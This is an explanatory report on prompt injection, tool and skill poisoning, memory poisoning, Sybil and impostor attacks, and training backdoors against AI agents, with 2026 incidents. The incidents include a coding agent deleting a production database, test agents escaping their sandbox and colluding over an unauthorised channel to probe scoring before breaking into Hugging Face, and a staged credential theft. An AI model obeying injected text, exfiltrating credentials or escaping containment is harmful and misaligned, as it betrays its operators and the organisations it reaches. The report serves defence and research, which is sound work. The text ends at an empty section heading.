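# Isolating an organisation's AI agents from ungoverned agents and limiting their access to sensitive systems

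## What governed and ungoverned agents are, and where they meet

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that the model can plan a step, use a tool, see the result and continue. Companies and public bodies run agents on their own documents, code and accounts. Their customers, suppliers and employees run agents too, and what one agent writes increasingly becomes input to another. Isolating an organisation's agents means limiting the effects of text from outside, by restricting which outside agents can reach the inside ones, what the inside ones can read and do, and where they can send data. Most of the tools for this, such as sandboxes, access rights and gateways, come from ordinary computer security. Agents need them more than other software does, because a language model cannot reliably tell a command from information.

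### The parts of an agent

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Australian research body Gradient Institute for the Australian government, divides the loop into three steps. The model plans how to make progress on the task, acts with its tools, and observes the outcome, then starts again. A chatbot that answers once and stops is not an agent by this definition.

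The harness is the software that connects the model to its instructions, its tools and the machine the harness runs on. The model only produces output such as text. The harness turns some of that output into actions, such as opening a file or sending a message, and returns the results to the model as input. It may pause for a person's approval, but it does not by itself isolate the agent. If the harness runs under an employee's account, the agent can reach whatever that employee can.

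Tools are operations the model can call through the harness, such as querying a database or sending mail. Memory is a store that the agent writes to in one session and reads in a later one, so text from a stranger can remain there after the conversation ends. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Clawed and Dangerous* that tool results and memory feed back into planning. Nobody can therefore determine in advance exactly what the agent will do, although it acts under somebody's authority and its actions have real effects.

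Agents make many of their connections through two protocols. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that links AI applications to data sources, tools and ready-made workflows. An MCP server exposes data, and the AI application connects to it as a client, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*. Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard that lets agents from different vendors discover each other through "agent cards", delegate tasks and exchange results over the web, according to Rijo's *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (2026). A2A joined the Agentic AI Foundation in August (A2A Protocol, *A New Chapter for A2A*, 2026). In a shop example from IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?*, an inventory agent reads stock levels through MCP, and an order agent places orders with suppliers' agents through A2A.

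A common protocol does not establish who is behind a message. The Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* reports that engineers at Eon, a cloud data platform, put three of their own assistant's specialist agents behind A2A. They found that the protocol did not carry the identity of the person making the request, even between one company's agents.

### Three tiers of governance

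Whether an agent is governed depends on which organisation is asking about it. A supplier's agent can be well governed by the supplier but outside the buyer's control. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum common governance that binds any two interacting agents.

Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent in the system. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' summary of the study, lists four powers the organisation has over each agent: to specify, inspect, monitor and intervene. The organisation sets each agent's objectives and permissions, reads its logs, and can stop it without asking anyone. An agent is governed when an organisation has these powers over it. An agent that runs on a vendor's model still belongs in this tier, because Reid and colleagues treat the organisation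 and its vendor as jointly deploying one agent.

Under federated governance, several organisations bring their agents into a shared environment whose rules they have all accepted. The rules are either negotiated among the organisations or set by an intermediary such as a marketplace. A buyer can then hold a supplier to agreed message formats, require joint tests, and take disputes through the agreed procedure. But the buyer cannot look inside the supplier's agent, known as the counterparty agent. The supplier controls that agent's design, configuration and running state, and by default its logs. The buyer also cannot reverse an order or data transfer on its own once it has crossed the boundary between them. It has to rely on cooperation, contract or the courts, all of which move at human speed.

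In open environments, the other agent is ungoverned, meaning that it is not bound by any rules the organisation sets, shares or can enforce. The organisation cannot switch it off or make it disclose anything, and may not know whose agent it is, or even whether it is an agent. The organisation can still decide whether to deal with the other party at all and what its own agent may do meanwhile. For example, it can lock its agent down or have it join voluntary standards with others. Reid and colleagues recommend assuming that any counterparty may be adversarial, however cooperative it first appears, because evidence from behaviour takes many interactions to build up and an adversary can manipulate it.

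That recommendation is a precaution and does not imply that most unfamiliar agents are malicious. An ungoverned agent may belong to a customer who wants a refund. Governed agents can also do a lot of damage. Reid and colleagues mention a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a live production database. The department's summary describes another case, from a public experiment in which several agents shared a file system and no outsider was involved. One agent referred to a contact list that did not exist and asked another to use it. The second created an empty file whose name implied that it held 93 contacts. The remaining agents took the file as proof that a list had existed and become corrupted, and they set about recovering it, even though people repeatedly told them it had never existed.

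Reid and colleagues write that an organisation enters a tier through its own deployment decisions, but a caution elsewhere in their study is hard to reconcile with this. Suppose a company builds a service for human customers or suppliers and classifies it under singular governance. If one of those customers starts using an AI browser, an independently governed agent joins the system without any decision by the company. Some organisations may therefore already be dealing with outside agents without having chosen to.

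### Where the agents meet

Reid and colleagues use "link" to mean any channel through which one agent affects another, which includes much more than conversation. The first five examples below are based on cases in their study, and the last is based on a scenario from Chen and colleagues.

- Direct messages: a supplier's agent answers a buyer's agent with a price.
- Service portals: a customer's agent files a refund dispute with a company's support agent.
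- Web pages and documents: an insurer's claims agent reads a form that the claimant's agent filled in.
- Shared repositories and calendars: coding agents of many contributors write to the same open-source codebase.
- Public tools and skills (add-ons that extend what an agent can do): an agent picks a product-comparison service from an open MCP directory.
- Personal agents that employees bring in: a developer installs the open-source agent OpenClaw, which then runs with the developer's own access to files and network.

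In the first two cases, the agents communicate live. A page, a code repository or a tool description can also carry one agent's text to another long after the first has stopped running, and it may not show that a machine wrote it. AI authorship is growing fastest in tools. Reid and colleagues cite work from the UK's AI Security Institute which found that signs of AI authorship in MCP servers rose from 6 per cent in early 2025 to 62 per cent a year later.

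An employee's personal agent is a special case because it starts out inside the organisation. It has the employee's access, but the organisation has neither specified it nor arranged to monitor it. Reid and colleagues note that people who use such agents as consumers approve the use themselves, without the risk and compliance checks that slow institutions down.

### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

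All these meeting points deliver text (or something the harness turns into text), and a language model takes in its text as a single stream. The developer's instructions, the user's request, a web page, a supplier's message and the model's own earlier reasoning follow one another in the context window, the material from which the model computes its next output. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C says that the model has no internal distinction between "data" and "instruction" and only predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word). He gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the model to approve it for interview, and the model may do so.

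Engineers fixed a similar fault in older systems. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, recalls that telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller could control the switch by whistling. In the 1980s, Signaling System 7 moved the control signals to a separate channel, and whistling stopped working. Parameterised queries similarly prevent a database engine from interpreting a user's input as a command.

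Language models instead rely on tags, which developers wrap around each stretch of text to mark it as system instructions, user input, the model's own output or a tool result. A model should weigh a tool result as information and never obey it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether the tags determine which role a model internally assigns to text. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations, so that the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. When they then gave the model a conversation about gardening, how the text sounded outweighed how it was tagged. The classifier rated the passages of model reasoning as 85 per cent likely to be reasoning with the correct tags, 83 per cent with no tags, and 85 per cent with the entire conversation tagged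 as user text.

Ye and colleagues report the same pattern in other models, so the evidence doesn't rest on one gardening conversation with one open model, gpt-oss-20b. They also ran 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data. The attempts succeeded 2 per cent of the time where the classifier measured the least confusion about roles, and 70 per cent where it measured the most.

Prompt injection is text that gets a model to follow instructions from someone with no authority to give them. It is called indirect prompt injection when the text is in a page or document the agent reads, rather than typed to the agent by a person. Untrusted content is any text or data from a source with no authority to instruct the agent. This includes the output of tools the organisation has approved, since an approved search tool will return text that strangers have published.

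None of this requires an attacker. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) attributes many real failures to harmless text that looks like an instruction, such as to-do notes, formatting hints and traces left by other software. An outside agent can divert an inside agent from its task just by leaving its working notes in a shared document.

Whether the fault is permanent is still disputed. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) regards delimiters and role labels as useful but not a hard security boundary. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists the separation of instructions from data as an open research problem and adds "if attainable". The preprint *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) goes further and offers a proof that perfect prevention is impossible in models that represent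 instructions and data in the same way and have no enforced separation between them. Even if the proof holds, it covers only that class of design. An organisation that deploys agents today has to plan for some text misleading the model. David C advises reducing the likelihood and impact of this, and says that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be the wrong place for a language model.

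### Deployment in mid-2026

Reid and colleagues interviewed people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups. They found that agents used inside organisations have fairly broad scope. These agents write code, do research for staff and organise schedules, and a person or a program can check the result. Agents that face the public have much narrower scope. They extract structured information from submitted documents or answer customers' questions from a handbook. When a public-facing system has several parts, it usually passes the case from one to the next, and often only one agent is active at a time.

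Agents rarely worked together deliberately, even within a single organisation. Those inside an organisation met mostly by accident, when two agents working for different people used the same document, calendar or codebase. Deliberate work between agents from different organisations was rarer still. Pactum's agents negotiate with suppliers for Walmart within set parameters, but the suppliers' negotiators are human for now. HappyRobot's agents negotiate freight rates with carriers, whose negotiators are also still mostly human. Adoption of A2A is limited too, with five of the 22 AI firms in Rijo's count using it.

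The study gives no numbers for how common each pattern is and is, by its own description, a snapshot of a fast-moving market. Interviews with organisations are also a poor way to find out what employees have installed without telling anyone. The findings do suggest that exposure came first from consumers' agents, which were already using company services, while bargaining between two companies' agents was still mostly a prospect.

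### An invented example: the purchasing agent

Consider a manufacturer, invented for illustration, that buys packaging and spare parts from several dozen suppliers. It gives the routine buying to an agent.

The agent reads messages that suppliers' agents send over A2A, the quotes and product sheets attached to them, and the catalogue pages they link to. Through MCP servers, it can also read the company's records of the prices it has paid and its contracts, including the terms it has granted to each supplier's competitors. The agent can answer suppliers, write notes to its memory and place orders that bind the company. The company governs this agent. It wrote the instructions, keeps the logs and can shut the agent down.

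Governance varies among the suppliers' agents. A few belong to firms that have signed a standing agreement with the manufacturer on message formats and disputes, so those dealings fall under federated governance. Others belong to firms that found the manufacturer's agent card and made contact, and no common rules cover them. One long-standing supplier has always replied through a sales clerk, who recently began letting a personal agent draft the replies.

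The first version of the purchasing agent is a single model with one context window and one standing login to everything it uses. The context window can contain a stranger's quote a few lines away from a competitor's confidential price, and the model that reads both can also send messages and place orders.

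## How an outside agent can change what an inside agent does

A supplier's agent has no login to the manufacturer's systems and can only send text. The text takes effect when the purchasing agent's model reads it and produces a different tool call because of it. The harness then carries out that call with the manufacturer's own access rights, so an order placed under outside influence looks like any other order in the records. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes the same problem with data theft, where the log shows only a successful, authorised call.

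Outside text can reach that point by six routes: as an instruction in a message, in a tool's description or output, through the agent's memory, through other agents, under a false name, or as an ordinary argument. Researchers have measured the message and tool routes far more thoroughly than the rest.

### Instructions in messages and documents

An outside agent's most direct route is to put an instruction in something the inside agent has to read for its work, such as an email, a quote or a code comment. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition to attack 13 models this way. In each of 41 scenarios, the agent had an ordinary task and the attacker controlled one piece of the material it would read. In one, the agent had to check an inbox for urgent messages, and the attacker wrote the body of one marketing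 email. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and then gave the user a final answer that showed no sign of it. The inbox attack succeeded if the agent marked an email about a contract deadline as read and left it out of its summary.

The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2 per cent) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several model families, so an attacker may not need to know which model a company uses.

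These rates could overstate or understate the risk. Participants saw the conversation up to the point of attack, knew exactly which action to aim for, and watched how the agent responded. A stranger writing to a company would have to guess most of this, and Dziemian and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for a single turn. But attackers had only one turn, whereas a supplier's agent can keep negotiating and adjust its approach. The total also includes attempts that participants never submitted for judging. About 13 per cent of the 67,634 attempts they did submit succeeded.

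An attack can also do damage without getting the agent to obey, and attack success rates don't measure that damage. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of 19 models, found that an average of 19.6 per cent of attacked runs ended in compromise, with a high of 41.9 per cent for a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano were both compromised in 8.4 per cent of attacked runs, but Haiku's task score fell from 75.0 to 52.6 per cent under attack, while GPT-5 Nano's fell only from 65.0 to 63.3 per cent.

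*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) used documents closer to what the purchasing agent reads. The study tested models that write compliance paperwork by injecting text into synthetic source documents. Attacks succeeded 10.7 per cent of the time against Claude Sonnet 5, 55.8 per cent against GPT-4o, and 84 to 90 per cent against three small open models. Success depended heavily on the attacker's goal. Against GPT-4o, attempts to override instructions worked in 30 per cent of trials, while attempts to falsify content worked in every trial. No override attempt worked against Claude Sonnet 5, and it leaked data in only 2 per cent of trials, so most of its failures came from other kinds of attack.

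*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that agents can't ignore every instruction in outside text, because many real tasks depend on what they find there. Agents often have to act on a setting in a configuration file, for example, or a condition that decides the next step. The paper notes that most benchmarks put the whole task in the user's prompt, which makes defences that discard outside context look better than they are. It tested eight defences on tasks that depend on context, and none was trustworthy, useful and fast at once. Similarly, if a supplier writes that the minimum order is now 500 units, the purchasing agent has to change the order, even though the same kind of source could also carry an attack.

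### Tool descriptions, tool outputs and skills

When an agent connects to an MCP server, the harness loads the names and descriptions of the server's tools into the context window, so the agent reads them before it uses any of the tools. In an attack called tool poisoning, someone writes an instruction into one of those descriptions.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPTox*, tested whether a poisoned tool description can change how an agent uses other tools, using 45 live MCP servers and 353 real tools. They added a poisoned tool to the list the agent saw, gave the agent a harmless request, and recorded which tool it called and with what details. The poisoned tool's description contained a false rule, which the agent then followed when using a legitimate tool, for example by reading a private file or sending a message to the wrong recipient. The poisoned tool itself never ran, so a permission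 check on it would not have prevented these actions.

Across 1,348 cases and 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded 36.5 per cent of the time on average, and 72.8 per cent of the time against OpenAI's o1-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but still in under 3 per cent of cases. More capable models were often more vulnerable, which Wang and colleagues attribute to their being better at following instructions. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates are probably out of date, but another result may hold for longer. When Wang and colleagues moved attack texts from benchmarks for injected tool outputs into tool descriptions, almost none worked. A model's resistance to attacks through one route is therefore a poor guide to its resistance through another.

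Skills carry a similar risk. Qu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*, found that poisoned skills succeeded in 11.6 to 33.5 per cent of cases across four agent frameworks and five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The tests began after the agent had loaded the skill, so the figures exclude the chance that the agent would not have picked it. Vendors confirmed four vulnerabilities and fixed two. One public marketplace in the study listed more than 631,000 skills and required no security review.

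Approved tools can deliver hostile text too. In an example from Anthropic, a connector to the code-hosting site GitHub passes every malware check but still loads a project description containing hostile text. A company can inspect a tool installed on its own machines and keep it at a fixed version. It has less control over a remote tool, because the operator can change the tool's behaviour after the company has approved it.

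Coding agents now help make many of these tools. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 tools from public MCP servers and searched each server's development history for traces of a coding agent, such as a co-author line, a configuration file or an automated account. This count is the source of the rise to 62 per cent of new servers that Reid and colleagues cite. Over the whole collection, 28 per cent of servers and 36 per cent of tools had such traces in their first month. The method misses unlabelled help, and it counts any server with a single trace, whether an agent wrote it from scratch or only helped.

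Claude Code accounts for 69 per cent of the marked servers, so tools from unrelated publishers may share an origin. Although AI authorship is not evidence of poisoning, a mistake that one coding agent tends to make could appear in many of these servers. Stein also found that tools that change something, rather than reading or analysing it, rose from 27 to 65 per cent of downloads between November 2024 and February 2026. An agent that follows a bad instruction is therefore more likely than before to have the means to carry it out.

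### Text that stays in memory

Suppose a supplier's agent mentions in a price quote that the manufacturer has agreed to skip inspection of incoming parts. The manufacturer's purchasing agent saves this to its memory as a fact about the supplier. Weeks later, the harness loads the note for a new order, and the model treats it as one of the company's own records. The original message is no longer in the context window, so the context doesn't show that the claim came from the supplier, which benefits from it.

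The note is also in the agent's own words. Ye and colleagues found that a model classifies text more by how it sounds than by how it is tagged, which suggests that the agent would find such a note harder to doubt than the supplier's message. This is an inference, because their experiments did not test memory.

An agent's memory includes more than its notes. Anthropic also counts project instruction files, shared workspaces and the folders where scheduled agents save their progress. Text planted in any of these reaches the agent again each time it starts.

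There is little evidence on memory poisoning. Chen and colleagues reviewed 50 papers and list it among nine recurring types of failure, but they judge research on the integrity of stored memory to be weak. The survey by Wang, Li and colleagues tabulates 37 attack papers up to October 2025, and only one targets an agent's memory. Success rates for attacks through messages and tools cannot be assumed to apply to memory attacks. A memory attack needs the agent to store the text, load it again at the right moment and then act on it, and any of these steps can fail.

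### Text that agents pass on

Two studies from 2024 drew attention to attacks that spread from agent to agent. One described Morris II, a worm for AI assistants, and the other, by Lee and Tiwari, introduced the term "prompt infection". In both, the injected text gets each agent to copy it into its own output, where the next agent reads it. The models in those studies are now old, and later work has looked more at the paths along which bad content can travel.

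Much of that content does not need to copy itself. Reid and colleagues describe how one agent can publish a faulty tool in a public registry, where many others find and use it. Agents may also react to the same price or rating, and each reaction changes the price or rating that the next agent sees. Reid and colleagues also cite Madkour and colleagues' warning that a compromised agent may reword malicious instructions as it forwards them, which would defeat a filter that looks for known wording.

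Poisoned training data can also change what an inside agent does. Reid and colleagues report that Boisvert and colleagues poisoned a small fraction of the recorded agent sessions used to train a model. The resulting agents leaked confidential information with over 80 per cent success when the attack was triggered, and the backdoor survived later training. Any organisation that built an agent on such a model would inherit the backdoor, even if its agent had never interacted with the attacker's.

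Outside text can gain credibility as agents pass it along inside an organisation. If the purchasing agent summarises a quote for the finance department's agent, the finance agent receives the content as a message from another internal agent. Anthropic warns about this in systems where a main agent sends smaller agents to do the reading. This can keep hostile text away from the main agent, but it can backfire if the main agent trusts the summary more than it would have trusted the source.

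People carry text between agents too. After an internal security exercise, Anthropic staff posted a working attack prompt in the company's chat system to discuss it. When someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read that chat, the staff added a marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

Testing agents one at a time reveals little about how one agent can change what another does. Reid and colleagues recommend compromising one agent in a test system and watching what the others do. Outside the laboratory, researchers have found hundreds of prompt injection attempts on Moltbook, a social platform for agents.

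### False identity and borrowed authority

A message may claim to come from the head of purchasing, a supplier with a standing agreement, or the company that makes the model. A model that has only the text cannot verify this. It can only judge whether the message is plausible, and an outside agent that runs on a language model is good at writing plausible messages.

Games with hidden roles give some idea of how well agents detect a liar. In WOLF, a benchmark based on the party game Werewolf, most players cooperate and a few secretly work against them. Reid and colleagues report that agents in the deceiving role won 70 per cent of games, although the game is roughly balanced for competent human players. The win rate does not separate skill at lying from weakness at spotting lies, and a game differs considerably from a purchase. Still, the result gives no reason to expect that an agent will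 recognise an impostor from the conversation alone.

A single party can also pose as many, which is known as a Sybil attack. One agent registers several identities that report good dealings with one another. If the purchasing agent looks up a new supplier in a reputation system, it finds a firm that many independent customers seem to recommend. Each review may be well formed and correctly signed, and the purchasing agent cannot discover by reading more of them that they all come from one party.

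A harmful instruction can reach an agent through its genuine user. In February 2026, as part of an authorised exercise, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into starting Claude Code with a prompt the researcher had written. The prompt looked like routine work but included a step that sent the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic's defences in the model check for actions that depart from what the user wants, but here the user had supplied the instruction. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

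The manufacturer has a similar weakness. If an employee pastes a supplier's "suggested instructions" into the purchasing agent, those instructions carry the employee's authority. Verifying the employee's identity would not prevent this, because the employee did send the instructions.

### Persuasion without an injected instruction

An outside agent can also change a decision by supplying reasons. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of product recommendations, tested a case between supplying reasons and injection. A provider controlled only the content attached to its own product. It could not see the user's data, change facts about the products or give the assistant new permissions. GPT-5 acted as the assistant and six other model settings played the users, in three simulated environments with 144 test cases per condition.

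With the provider's steering text in place, the share of simulated users who approved its product rose by 77.4 percentage points in one environment, 47.0 in another and 33.7 in the third, averaged over the six. The assistant did most of the persuading, using what it knew of the user's requirements to explain why the provider's product suited that user. This was still prompt injection, because the steering text contained general directions to the assistant. The users were also language models, whose choices may not match those of people. But the recommendations could be relevant and factually accurate, and the user made the final choice, so a check for false statements or forbidden actions could have passed them.

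In some experiments, one agent changed what others did without giving them instructions. In a 2026 study by Kraidia and colleagues, which Reid and colleagues summarise, several agents debated questions with known answers. Adding one persuasive agent that argued for a false answer cut the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points and moved more than 30 per cent of the group towards that answer. Reid and colleagues link this weakness to training that disposes models to cooperate. They also describe a conformity bias, in which an agent settles on whatever the others appear to believe.

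Debate makes this kind of influence easier because the agents' task is to reconsider their answers in light of what others say. The purchasing agent is more exposed when it negotiates than it would be if it only compared quotes against a fixed list, because it has to weigh claims about shortages, rising costs and rival buyers that it often cannot check. Some of those claims will be bluffs, while others may be true and well argued. Reid and colleagues cite work by Zhu and colleagues in which more capable agents got significantly better outcomes in negotiations with other agents. A supplier could therefore gain an advantage over the manufacturer without any attack, by paying for a better model.

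Agents can also mislead each other by accident. A manufacturer and its supplier may agree on a message format with a field called "authorised" but define the field differently. The manufacturer may use it to mean that a manager has approved the budget, while the supplier takes it to mean a binding order. Each agent then acts correctly by its own company's definition, and the manufacturer receives goods when it only wanted a price.

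### How often attacks succeed, and how repetition adds up

Most of the success rates above describe a single attempt, and an attacker can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to the lowest and highest rates from the competition and to two lower rates.

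| Success rate per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 4.9% | 39.4% | 99.3% |
| 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 58.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Anthropic reports that a single attack attempt against Claude Opus 4.7, which is no longer its newest model, succeeded roughly 0.1 per cent of the time on Agent Red Teaming, a benchmark run by the AI security firm Gray Swan. When the attacker made 100 attempts, changing the text in response to earlier failures, the success rate rose to around 5 or 6 per cent. It would have been 9.5 per cent if each attempt had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of success.

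Part of the difference could be rounding. A true rate of 0.055 per cent rounds to 0.1 and gives 5.4 per cent after 100 attempts. Another likely cause is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, which always pulls the result below the figure for independence. As an invented example, suppose attacks succeed 1.6 per cent of the time in one scenario out of 16 and never in the other 15. The average per attempt is still 0.1 per cent, but the attacker succeeds in about 5 per cent of scenarios after 100 attempts on each, and in just over 6 per cent after 1,000, because attacks can only succeed in the weak scenario.

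Adaptation has the opposite effect, because an attacker learns from each failure. Anthropic's two figures do not show how much each effect contributes, or whether success levels off after 100 attempts. The 63 per cent in the table is therefore the formula's result for 1,000 attempts, not a measurement of Opus 4.7.

Repeated injection attempts can soon succeed against a model with little resistance. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, by asking it to summarise text containing a harmless injected tool call. Attempts were close to independent, and cumulative success reached 86.1 per cent after three and 99.6 per cent after ten. A warning in the model's instructions made almost no difference after ten attempts, with success at 99.4 per cent. Sending the same prompt ten times was less effective, at 93.6 per cent, because a prompt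 that had failed once was more likely to fail again.

Dziemian and colleagues found that successes against each model grew roughly in line with the number of attempts throughout the competition, which gives no sign that attackers were running out of ideas. The total counts different successful attacks on the same scenario separately, so it cannot be used to calculate the chance of a first success.

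A low score on a fixed set of attacks may also be a poor guide to how an agent handles new ones. Wang and colleagues found that 14 of the 37 attack papers they reviewed used automated search to produce the hostile text, while developers of defences still tested mainly against handwritten templates. Gray Swan now runs new rounds of its competition. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the model developer Reflection, lists six between the last quarter of 2025 and August 2026.

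For the manufacturer, n in the formula is the number of hostile attempts, which may be far below the number of messages. The purchasing agent could read 10,000 honest quotes without facing an attack. But the manufacturer does not know n in advance, and an attacker with its own agent can easily raise it. To keep the chance of any success below 1 per cent over 1,000 independent attempts, the success rate per attempt would have to be about 0.001 per cent, a hundredth of the figure for Opus 4.7. If the agent has memory, a single success may keep affecting orders until someone finds the note.

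The attacker can also spread its attempts over many companies. If the success rate is 0.1 per cent, a message sent to 1,000 purchasing agents succeeds once on average. Reid and colleagues point out that many organisations rely on the same few models, so their agents' failures are likely to coincide. A message that works on one agent may then work on a large share of the others on the same day.

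## What happened when agents ran without common rules in 2026

In 2026 agents did unplanned damage on live systems, outside the benchmark attacks in which researchers choose the target and decide what counts as success. The damage first involved personal agents that enthusiasts ran on their own computers, and later occurred during tests at AI developers and a government institute. In most of the later cases, the outside agents broke into other organisations' systems or submitted forms to them directly, without needing to influence another agent.

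### OpenClaw, Moltbook and ClawHub

People run OpenClaw on their own computers and direct it through messaging services such as WhatsApp and Telegram. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), which examined the code as of February, reports that OpenClaw can run commands, control a browser and execute programs. Moltbook, a social network for agents, and ClawHub, a marketplace for skills, became popular alongside OpenClaw early in the year.

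On 31 January, researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could read and change Moltbook's database. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the database included login tokens for 1.5 million agents, about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Some of those conversations contained keys to OpenAI accounts. Anyone with an agent's login token could post as that agent.

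Moltbook's database had no rules on which records each visitor could read or change. The site's founder had said publicly that AI wrote all of its code. The first fix stopped outsiders from reading the most sensitive tables, but they could still rewrite posts, and Wiz edited a live one to prove it. Posts remained open to such changes until nearly three hours after Wiz first made contact.

Wiz confirmed the exposure and warned that an intruder could have planted instructions for thousands of agents to read. It does not report that anyone else used the exposure.

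It is also unclear how far the agents acted on their own. The 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each, and the site could not check whether an "agent" was actually a person with a script. Gal Nagli of Wiz concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Striking conversations on Moltbook are therefore poor evidence of what agents do unprompted, although they do suggest that an organisation cannot tell from a post who or what wrote it.

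The security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on the ClawHub marketplace and found that 341, or 12 per cent, were malicious, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. Of these, 335 included instructions to install a supposed prerequisite that was really a program for stealing data from Macs. According to SC Media, the 335 seemed to come from a single campaign, so the 12 per cent figure is a poor guide to the number of separate attackers.

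Other counts of malicious skills differ. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, cites Bitdefender's estimate that about 17 per cent of the skills it analysed in the first weeks were malicious. VPNCentral's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* gives a total of 1,184 malicious skills by 5 February. They came from 12 accounts, one of which had uploaded 677. Any GitHub account more than a week old could publish on ClawHub. Once a user installed a skill, it had the agent's own authority and could use the same files and logged-in sessions.

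All these counts come from companies that sell security products, although several of them independently found the same data-stealing program. The malicious skills were real, and VPNCentral reports that they were downloaded thousands of times. But a download does not necessarily lead to an infection, and none of these figures is a count of victims.

### Agents with real accounts under attack

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues (2026) set up OpenClaw agents with real accounts and tested how people could misuse them. Each agent could use the chat service Discord, and the researchers encouraged the agents to open their own email accounts, which took a lot of human help. The agents answered routine emails by themselves and referred unusual or suspicious ones to their owners. They had unrestricted access to the command line, in some cases with administrator rights, and no limits on their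 tools. Four agents shared one Discord server and two shared another, along with their owners and, in some cases, other people.

Two of the agents' failures matter most for dealings with outsiders. In one, an agent relied on a file that someone other than its owner could edit, and editing it could change what the agent did. In the other, a person gave an agent orders while impersonating someone else.

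The agents ran without controls on who could write their instructions and without an identity check outside the conversation. OpenClaw takes its configuration from text files in the agent's workspace, and these agents could rewrite any of those files, including their own operating instructions.

The study describes cases involving half a dozen named agents, so it doesn't measure how often agents fail. The researchers also removed restrictions that a careful company would keep. An agent with read-only instructions and no command line might have done much less in response to the same messages. But the setup resembles how an enthusiast might install OpenClaw at home, or how an employee might install it at work without asking.

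### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) traces the intrusion to a malicious dataset, whose hidden code ran on the machine that processed it. The intruder then collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. It reached a limited set of internal datasets, but the company found no sign of tampering with the public models, datasets or software packages.

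Two boundaries failed at Hugging Face. Uploaded data could run as code, and a machine that handled strangers' uploads gave access to credentials that worked elsewhere. The company's monitoring, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, detected the break-in from several alerts taken together. The company then closed the entry route, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials. It also changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response.

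The intruder left a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face first tried to analyse them with leading commercial models. No usage policy had stopped the attacker, but the providers' safety filters blocked Hugging Face's requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours an analysis that it says would usually take days.

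When Hugging Face published its account, it did not know whose agents were involved. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that they were probably its own, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The agents had been taking a cybersecurity test, and SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) notes that they exploited vulnerabilities in their sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain them.

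METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and hundreds had joined the attack. METR judged that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. This is the least certain part of the account, because investigators have to infer motives from what agents did and wrote.

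These agents were governed from OpenAI's perspective but ungoverned from Hugging Face's. For a week after the attack, Hugging Face had no way to find out whom to ask about them. It could not tell whether the attack was a test that had gone wrong or a criminal campaign.

### Intrusions that the victims did not notice

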